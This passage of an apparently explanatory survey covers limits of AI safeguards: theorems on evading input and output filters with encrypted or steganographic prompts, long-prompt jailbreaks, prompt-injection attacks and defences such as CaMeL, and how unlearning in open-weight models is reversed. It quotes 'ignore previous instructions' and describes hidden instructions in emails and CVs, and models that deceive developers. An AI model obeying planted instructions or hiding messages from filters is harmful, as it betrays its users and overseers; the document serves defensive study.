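Ball and colleagues constructed the target model for the proof. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot carries out step 3, but the cipher tests by Zhu and colleagues point to a milder version of the problem in current models. A filter built on a small model might pass a coded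 request that a larger model understands.

Two further results cover much stronger filters, including any that run in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical program. In both, the target model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing an encryption key. Such cooperation would require sabotage or a model that deliberately deceives its developer.

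The prompt theorems do not rule out several defences. They assume black-box access, so they don't cover a probe that reads activations. To follow the hidden request, the target model has to decrypt it during its computation, where a probe might detect it, though the proof doesn't show that a probe would succeed. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the time-lock puzzle, but it would need about as much computation as the model, and its developer would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. A service that accepts only a short list of fixed requests gives users no way to include a hidden message. Rewriting each prompt might also scramble the message, but Ball and colleagues prove that this fails if someone can make a watermark that survives the same rewriting.

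### Harm that nobody can see in the output

An output filter might still catch the harmful answer, so Ball and colleagues prove a separate result about outputs. For any language model, they construct a similar model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the new model's harmful outputs from the original model's harmless ones. This holds even for filters that run for longer than the model.

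The new model hides a time-lock puzzle in its word choices, this time one too hard for any efficient program to solve. An output counts as harmful if the hidden message is harmful, as determined by a "harmfulness oracle". The oracle represents what eventually happens in the world and isn't a program anyone could run.

This definition of harm makes the theorem a poor description of weapons recipes. A recipe is useful only if its reader can understand it, and a filter may then be able to recognise it too. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem fits outputs whose effects appear later, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending excluding certain clients. They argue that in some such cases the only way to judge an action is to carry it out, though a company could still try the plan on a small scale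 first.

Ball and colleagues prove that no method of building filters outside a model will work for every possible model and every possible definition of harm. They conclude that such filters cannot make a model safe, which is a broader claim than their proofs support. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a filter can work for a particular model and a particular harm.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

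Vassilev (2025) claims more broadly in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that whatever policy a developer sets, some adversarial prompt will evade it. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev is a scientist, announced the result that June and described it as proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

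The argument extends the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, by which any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a version that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns statements of this form, where *x* is a string of text and *n* is a number:

"Every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits."

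Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one string, so the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs this string" is true of all but finitely many strings. Suppose a computer can check proofs of such statements. Someone could then write a program that searches through strings and possible proofs until it finds a valid proof for some string, then outputs that string.

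This search program would be short. It contains the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest is the same for every *n*. If the fixed part took 10,000 bits and *n* were a million, the whole program would take about 10,020 bits. Yet it would output a string that, according to the proof it had found, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This contradiction means that no such proof can exist, although the statement is true of infinitely many strings.

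Vassilev applies this argument to prompts that a policy forbids. But the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail stops it. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the statement concerns prompts that are already blocked.

Chaitin's theorem can't imply that every guardrail lets something harmful through. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a finite rule, and no harmful prompt gets past it. The theorem still applies to the prompts it refuses, because refusing a prompt doesn't make its shortest program any easier to establish. This objection comes from reading the preprint's proof, not from a published critique.

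Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length. But this limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list could in principle sort them correctly. The list would be impossibly large, as Vassilev implies by remarking that Earth lacks the resources to test every prompt, but this obstacle is practical rather than logical. The proof also includes a case in which the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to confirm this false statement as support for the theorem.

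The headline claim needs two more premises. The first is that no program can correctly sort all harmful prompts from all harmless ones. The second is that the guardrail always reaches a decision and accepts every harmless prompt. If such a guardrail also blocked every harmful prompt, it would be the sorting program that the first premise rules out, so it must let at least one harmful prompt through. The first premise is plausible where harm depends on what a program will do when someone runs it. The second is unrealistic, since working filters refuse some harmless requests. A developer can avoid the conclusion by accepting more wrong refusals, though this may make the model much less useful.

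NIST recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates against newly found attacks, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This advice doesn't depend on Gödel, because the success of the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues is reason enough to follow it.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

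Refusal training usually leaves harmful replies possible, and under certain conditions a long enough prompt can make them likely again, as Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove. They treat the model's probability distribution P as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

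The weight α is the bad component's share of the mixture before anyone enters a prompt. Training can make α tiny, but each prompt changes the mixture weights. If the text so far is more likely under the bad component, P₋, than under the other component, the model's next words will follow P₋ more closely, just as new evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses.

The theorem has three conditions:

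- α is above zero.
- P₋ behaves badly on average, with a score below zero on a scale from −1 to 1.
- The components stay distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋, however long the text already is.

An attacker can build the prompt from sentences that P₋ would write. After *n* of them,

average log odds > ln[α/(1 − α)] + *n*β

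Suppose α is one in a million and β is 1 (both figures are invented). The right-hand side then reaches zero, which means even odds, after about 14 sentences. If better training made the bad component a million times rarer, reducing α to one in a trillion, the prompt would only have to be twice as long, about 28 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues show that, with an extra condition on how much the components can differ, a fixed safety instruction placed before the user's text gives only finite protection. A user can also spread the attack over many short messages. Generating several answers and choosing the best doesn't guarantee safety either. In experiments with Llama models, prompts built by this method caused bad behaviour. The experiments also gave early signs that RLHF makes the undesired behaviour more distinguishable. If so, RLHF would increase β and shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

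The theorem needs its third condition, because without it a model could have a harmful behavior that no prompt makes more likely. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and write an insult in one sentence out of every thousand. Insults would have a probability above zero, but no prompt could make them more common. Real models do respond to their prompts, so the question is how strongly one harmful sentence makes another more likely. Training a model to recover from a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues did, weakens that link. This training works less well after longer openings, which fits the pattern that Wolf and colleagues describe.

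The theorem covers a model on its own, without the safeguards an operator can add, such as a limit on prompt length or a separate classifier that looks for the long passages of bad behaviour the attack requires. It also doesn't apply to a behaviour that the developer has removed completely, though complete removal is hard to verify.

### Is there a floor under the rate of harm?

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) consider a trained model together with a filter. They assume that training is "support-preserving", meaning that every output possible before training is still possible afterwards. It follows almost immediately that harmful outputs remain possible, because multiplying a positive probability by a positive number never gives zero. They then propose that any filter limited to a certain number of queries to the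 model must let through at least a fixed share of harmful outputs, which they call a harm floor.

This claim is too strong as stated. Like Vassilev's claim, it fails for a filter that refuses everything, so it must also require that the system stay useful. One of the paper's lower bounds also shrinks in proportion to the number of queries, so it would approach zero as the filter did more work.

In the experiments, the simplest filter drew up to 64 answers from a model and returned the one with the fewest warning signs. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 12% and then to 9%. For all three models and all three filters in the detailed results, the rate fell by two or three percentage points between 16 queries and 64, the largest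 number tested. Dutt and colleagues call this a plateau above zero, but their results don't show whether the rate would keep falling with more queries.

The experiments are also better evidence about keyword filters than about filtering in general. The filters scored answers largely by their wording, and another keyword-based program labeled which answers were harmful. Many of the harmful answers that got through used an educational tone that the keywords missed. Dutt and colleagues caution that the measured rates aren't definitive lower bounds for other safeguards.

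### Rulebooks for agents

An agent that writes and runs its own programs raises a different problem, because harm may depend on what a program does much later. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether it may run. The programs can perform any computation and have no time limit. The gatekeeper must support each verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check.

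The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A program that performs a calculation and then does something forbidden is safe if and only if the calculation never ends. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program of this kind could also identify every calculation that never ends, which Turing's result rules out.

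Pérez-Acle gives an example of a program that nobody can currently certify as safe. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true.

| Rule | Can finite evidence prove every violation? | Can finite evidence prove every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
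| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

A time limit makes all three rules checkable, but checking can be slow. A program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then act contrary to the verdict, so any verdict reached before the time limit will be wrong. A gatekeeper that never errs must therefore spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them.

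The gatekeeper can still be safe if it doesn't have to approve every safe program. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's core, admits only those it can prove safe. A developer can also run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action when the program attempts it. Pérez-Acle also advises rule-writers to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed record before it acts, because one finite record can then prove compliance.

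Ordinary programs may seldom cause the problem. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. A test of only the first eight steps missed about 30% of the unsafe programs in the longest group, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Real agents don't write random programs, so these rates don't apply to them. An attacker can also delay a violation until after any fixed-length test ends.

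### Building systems from parts proved safe

Other papers use the same mathematics to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that its behaviour always meets a given standard. They rely on Rice's theorem, which states that if some programs have a given behavioural property and others don't, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts this but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs. A developer can start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if each layer of a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, a stack of such layers does too. An agent that runs a model in a loop may never stop, but capping the number of rounds guarantees that it will.

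Melo and colleagues also propose a wrapper that works with any model that is guaranteed to halt. A judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output known to be acceptable, so the combined system always satisfies the judge. The judge is easy to write if the rule is that an output must be a number between 0 and 1. It is harder to write one that can tell whether an answer would help a poisoner, which is the problem classifiers already face. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

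Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite systems that always stop still provides no general guarantee. No single method can certify a safety property across all finite systems, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether a system that is safe now will stay safe after it rewrites itself.

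Gumbau Mezquita concedes that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, even if it could take impractically long. For a developer releasing one fixed model, this matters more than the general result. Self-modifying systems are harder to check, but a developer could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, though this would mean rejecting some safe ones. In practice, the larger obstacle today is that, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can yet scale such proofs to large models.

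### How often failures occur and what they cost to find

Proof that a successful attack exists doesn't show how hard the attack is to find. Suppose an existence theorem applies to two models, but one random attempt in 500 breaks the first and one in a trillion breaks the second. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, a random search would cost 50 cents on average for the first model and a billion dollars for the second.

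The first rate is close to the one Nasr and colleagues measured in one challenge of their competition. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding universal jailbreaks also differed widely between products, and none of the theorems predicts that difference.

Some of the proofs describe attacks that take little computation. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the attacker can write a harmful prompt about as quickly as an innocent one, but the attack works only on a model designed to decode that prompt. The prompt length in Wolf and colleagues' theorem depends on α and β, which researchers have to estimate separately for each model.

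A safeguard's failure rate also depends on who uses the system. Pérez-Acle's short tests made few errors on random programs, but every gatekeeper that answered before the time limit failed against a program written to defeat it.

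## Protecting agents from instructions hidden in what they read

In prompt injection, someone other than the user writes instructions into an email, a web page or a file, and an agent that reads them while working for the user may carry them out. Refusal training and most filters are meant to stop users with harmful aims, but here the user is usually the victim. An agent that can send email or make payments can do serious damage by following such instructions, and the user may not notice because most people read only the agent's final reply.

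### Why a model may obey text it was only asked to read

An email assistant receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails as one long sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Labels can mark where an email starts, but nothing forces the model to treat the labelled text differently. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, the candidate can hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

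Security specialists often compare this with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. A vulnerable website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type a command and the database will run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

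In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He points out that a language model has no separate channels for commands and data, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that others can trick into misusing the privileges someone has given it. Developers should therefore assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and limit what it can achieve. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model.

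His argument explains why nobody has found a complete fix inside the model, but it doesn't prove that none is possible. It also doesn't rule out a boundary in the software around the model.

### Marking untrusted text and training models to ignore it

The simplest defences change only the prompt, for example by putting outside text between special markers. They are easy to add and can reduce attacks' success. In tests with *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, one prompt-level defence cut the success rate from 8.7% to 2.1% on GPT-5.4 Mini without reducing ordinary performance. On the older GPT-4o Mini, it cut the rate only from 52% to 40%. David C recommends marking outside text to make attacks harder, but warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can rephrase them endlessly.

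Developers can also train the model itself, by showing it examples in which a document contains an instruction and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, was the only one of several added defences to give a measurable improvement in *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark. But it was also among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Like refusal training, this training makes bad behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out.

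### Restricting what the agent can do

Other defences are designed to limit the harm if the model is fooled. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action.

A customer-service agent, for example, might choose only from a fixed list of actions and never see their results. An agent that collects invoices could have a separate model read each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could then be wrongly included, but it couldn't make the agent send other files to a stranger. David C relays a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

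CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies this idea to more varied tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that Northgate Plumbing emailed today. The email contains a real invoice and a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program:

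```
email = find_email(sender="Northgate Plumbing", date="today")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the first line and stores the email. The planning model never reads it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The hidden line may fool this model, but all it can do is return a wrong amount or account number.
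4. The interpreter records that both values came from the email.
5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the values against a policy. The policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has already saved, and otherwise require the user's approval.
6. If the payment passes the check, the interpreter makes it.

The inbox stays private because the program has no step that forwards it, and the hidden line can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. The guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is, but it doesn't ensure that the plumber gets paid. An attacker who can alter the account number can redirect the money unless the policy catches the change.

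The guarantee also depends on the interpreter working correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped develop CaMeL, report that its software can miss indirect influence, so a value may keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined it. Engineers can fix such faults, but until they do, the software provides weaker protection than the design.

### The tasks CaMeL loses

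AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel, along with 35 goals for an attacker. *AutoDojo* reports results on three of these four areas:

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Highest attack success rate without a defence | Highest attack success rate with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 67% | 26% | 58.6% | 0% |
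| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 53% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 28% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

CaMeL lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's completion rate on ordinary tasks by about 25 percentage points and the attack success rate by only seven. This tradeoff looks poor partly because the attacks were fairly weak. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues was far more successful against the related GPT-5 Mini.

Most of the losses occur because the planning model has to write the full program before it receives any data. It can't plan for "do what my landlord's email asks", because the steps are in the email. It also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so developers have to document those formats.

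CaMeL lowers task completion less when the planning model is better. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the plan has to anticipate every window and pop-up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of CaMeL for these agents kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. A task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without CaMeL, the protected agent completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first.

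### Attacks that stay within the plan

An attacker can supply false data instead of instructions. In tests for *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time against an undefended agent, but planted data succeeded 49.1% of the time. CaMeL without policies reduced the success rate of planted data to 25.0%. Only its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped all these attacks.

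A related attack, branch steering, tricks the agent into taking the wrong branch of its own plan. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already included closing cookie notices, so it clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack, and asking a second model to check didn't reliably help. Policies for clicks are hard to write because a click at a given point on the screen might close a notice or confirm a purchase. A policy that checks the agent's web requests has more information to use, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how to judge the meaning of free text inside a valid request.

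Combining protected agents can also break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database, and the second put a summary of it into its request to the third. The third treated that request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack in their tests, but lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by an average of about three more points.

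*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), written by employees of a security company, lists further gaps. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, though it may contain text pasted from a malicious page. It doesn't check the final answer, so a summary could repeat an attacker's instruction to a human reader. Secrets can also leak indirectly, for instance if the number of times a program contacts a website depends on a private number.

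The approach may also work less well where a single tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* tested a gate based on CaMeL's principle for agents that run shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and found no clear reduction in attacks. The test did not cover CaMeL itself.

### How often attackers succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition, the largest public test covered here that involved only injection and has published totals. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate against Opus 4.5, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

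These rates don't directly measure real-world risk. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger, information that real attackers often lack. But in most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official attack success rate.

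Successful attacks increased roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. Attacks that beat the strongest model, Opus 4.5, also worked most often on other models. Dziemian and colleagues selected 44 of these attacks, which worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks they selected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests only with attacks that beat weak models will therefore learn little about how well a strong model resists attack.

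The organisers have since run more rounds, the latest in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. An earlier challenge, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), covered 44 scenarios but also let participants attack agents directly through chat, so its results don't measure prompt injection alone.

Anthropic publishes prompt injection rates for its own models. The figures below are for its 2026 models. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 and the Opus 4.8 coding test, and The Decoder reported those in the remaining two rows in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

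| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
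| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The last two rows show a real improvement on the same test. In the coding results, Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6, either because the newer model was weaker at this or because the test was harder.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the older Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, so some scenarios probably resisted repeated attacks. David C advises operators to log failed tool calls, because an attacker refining an injection is likely to cause some.

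Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same attackers.

### Which guarantees come from design

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams, which also persist despite better defences (Fortune, 2025). The company still expects to reduce the risk by finding and fixing attacks quickly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to search for attacks automatically. Anthropic's low rates for Opus 5 don't contradict OpenAI's view, since test results are not a guarantee.

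In the invoice example, the agent's design can guarantee that it won't forward the inbox and, with a suitable policy, that it won't pay an unknown account without asking. The agent still depends on the quarantined model to read the right amount from the email. Asking the user to approve every payment would also guard against a wrong amount, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

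If an agent must read a message before deciding what to do, its developer can't fix its whole plan in advance. The developer can still withhold dangerous tools or limit payments, and those limits hold even if the model is fooled. Within those limits, the user depends on the model's behaviour, and developers can report only how often the model has resisted particular attackers in tests.

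## Unlearning and tamper resistance in open-weight models

The limits that protect an agent and the classifiers that screen a chatbot are both in the software around the model, so neither restricts someone who runs a downloaded copy. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch it off. The developer also can't ban users, because there are no accounts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that developers can't limit access to verified researchers either, because anyone can get the weights.

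The remaining safeguards are those the developer has built into the weights. Refusal training is one, but even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it. The effects of filtering the training data lasted much longer in tests by O'Brien and colleagues, but the developer has to decide what to leave out before pretraining. For a model that already exists, developers can try unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, and tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make a safeguard hard to undo.

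### How unlearning works

An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as papers on enhancing pathogens, and the retain set covers what it should keep, such as general biology. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a total, called the loss, with one term for each set:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

The number α sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving the model's other abilities. In the simplest version, gradient difference, the retain term measures how badly the model predicts the retain set, and the forget term is the negative of the same measure for the forget set. Reducing the total makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Without the retain term, training could achieve that by making the model worse at everything.

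Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that many later studies use as their test case, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on the model's internal activations instead of on its predictions:

loss = ‖*h*(*f*) − *c* · *u*‖² + α × ‖*h*(*r*) − *h*₀(*r*)‖²

Here *f* is text from the forget set and *r* is text from the retain set. The activations at a chosen layer are *h* for the model in training and *h*₀ for an unchanged copy. Training goes through these steps:

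1. The developer draws a random direction *u* and a size *c*, and keeps both fixed.
2. The model reads forget text. The first term is the squared distance between its activations and the random target *c* · *u*.
3. The model and the unchanged copy both read retain text. The second term is the squared distance between their activations.
4. Training changes the weights in a few layers to reduce the total, then repeats the process with new text.

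Suppose a layer has only two activations. On forget text they are (3, 1) and the target is (0, 5), so the first term is 3² + 4² = 25. On retain text they are (2, 2) but were (2, 1) in the original model, so the squared distance is 1. If α is 100, the second term is 100 and the total is 125, so most of the loss comes from the slight drift on harmless text. Training will therefore correct that drift before it goes much further with the forgetting.

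After enough training steps, text about dangerous biology produces activations close to noise at the chosen layer, so the later layers receive little usable information. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested a published RMU version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions was 29.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model and 25% for guessing. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

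RMU does well on these scores, but its loss does not measure where the facts are stored. Training can reduce the first term by scrambling the signal as it passes through the model, without erasing the facts.

### Telling removal from suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test of whether a model has lost a set of facts or is only suppressing them. If the facts are only suppressed, undoing the suppression for some may bring back the others as well, whereas lost facts each have to be taught again.

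Deeb and Roger define removal strictly, requiring that the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer be zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment.

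They chose facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split each set of facts into five parts. After applying unlearning to all five, they retrained the model on four parts (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). The retraining couldn't teach the model the answers in the fifth part, so any large rise in its score on that part had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

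With Llama 3 8B as the main model, they tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on retained subjects fell by no more than 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate (the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining) was at least 88%. The rate isn't corrected for guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived. If the original scored 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, or 80% of the original's margin over chance. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained subjects to 25%, retraining brought back much of the unlearned knowledge.

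Deeb and Roger got a different result for invented birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance, for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. Some unlearning benchmarks use such fictional facts, so they can make a method look much better than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

Łucki and colleagues used a different approach and reached a similar view. They compared RMU with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and with ordinary refusal training on the same topics.

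| WMDP-Bio accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| With the safeguard | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After cancelling certain directions in the activations, with no change to the weights | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Ten harmless examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have still been in the model. The last row is stronger evidence of this, because the weights were unchanged. By this measure, RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training, which it was supposed to improve on. RMU did better against attempts to read answers out of the model's middle layers, where it held accuracy to about 32%, compared with 48% for refusal training. Łucki and colleagues gave themselves full access to the weights, though Li and colleagues had built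 RMU for attackers who can only send prompts.

A model that passes such tests may still retain the knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. Their test also needs separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

### Training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs

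Many unlearning methods are meant to make a model answer like one that was never trained on the dangerous material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if a method did this perfectly.

Lee and colleagues trained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on English and Korean text, and a second one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two were practically indistinguishable. Anyone testing only those outputs would have concluded that the bilingual model had forgotten its Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only model, evidently because some of its Korean had survived in the weights.

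However, a model that started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. The new model learns the behavior shown in the original's outputs but seems mostly not to acquire its suppressed capabilities.

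Lee and colleagues therefore tried unlearning first, then distilling the unlearned model (the teacher) into a student. This slowed relearning substantially for all three unlearning methods they tested, in some cases to nearly the rate of a model trained on filtered data. It worked less well when the teacher was poor. In the arithmetic test, where the aim was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the teacher produced by RMU was only 62% accurate on addition and subtraction, and its student resisted relearning less than the others.

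Distilling into a blank model means training from scratch, which is expensive, so they also tested a cheaper version that starts from a damaged copy:

starting weights = (1 − *m*) × unlearned weights + *m* × *b* × random noise

The student starts as the unlearned model when *m* is 0 and retains nothing of that model when *m* is 1. The number *b* sets the strength of the noise. More damage gives more resistance but takes more computing power to repair. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would require labeling all of it.

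This is the most promising unlearning result so far, though the main experiments used small models and artificial tasks. Lee and colleagues also report better resistance on the WMDP questions. For a leading model, 60% of the computing power is very expensive. A company that already planned to distil its model would pay much less, since it would only have to add the unlearning step.

### What people mean by deletion

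*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists and lawyers, argues that "unlearning" covers several different goals, and that achieving one may do nothing for the others. Yet lawmakers and companies often discuss unlearning as if it were like deleting a row from a database.

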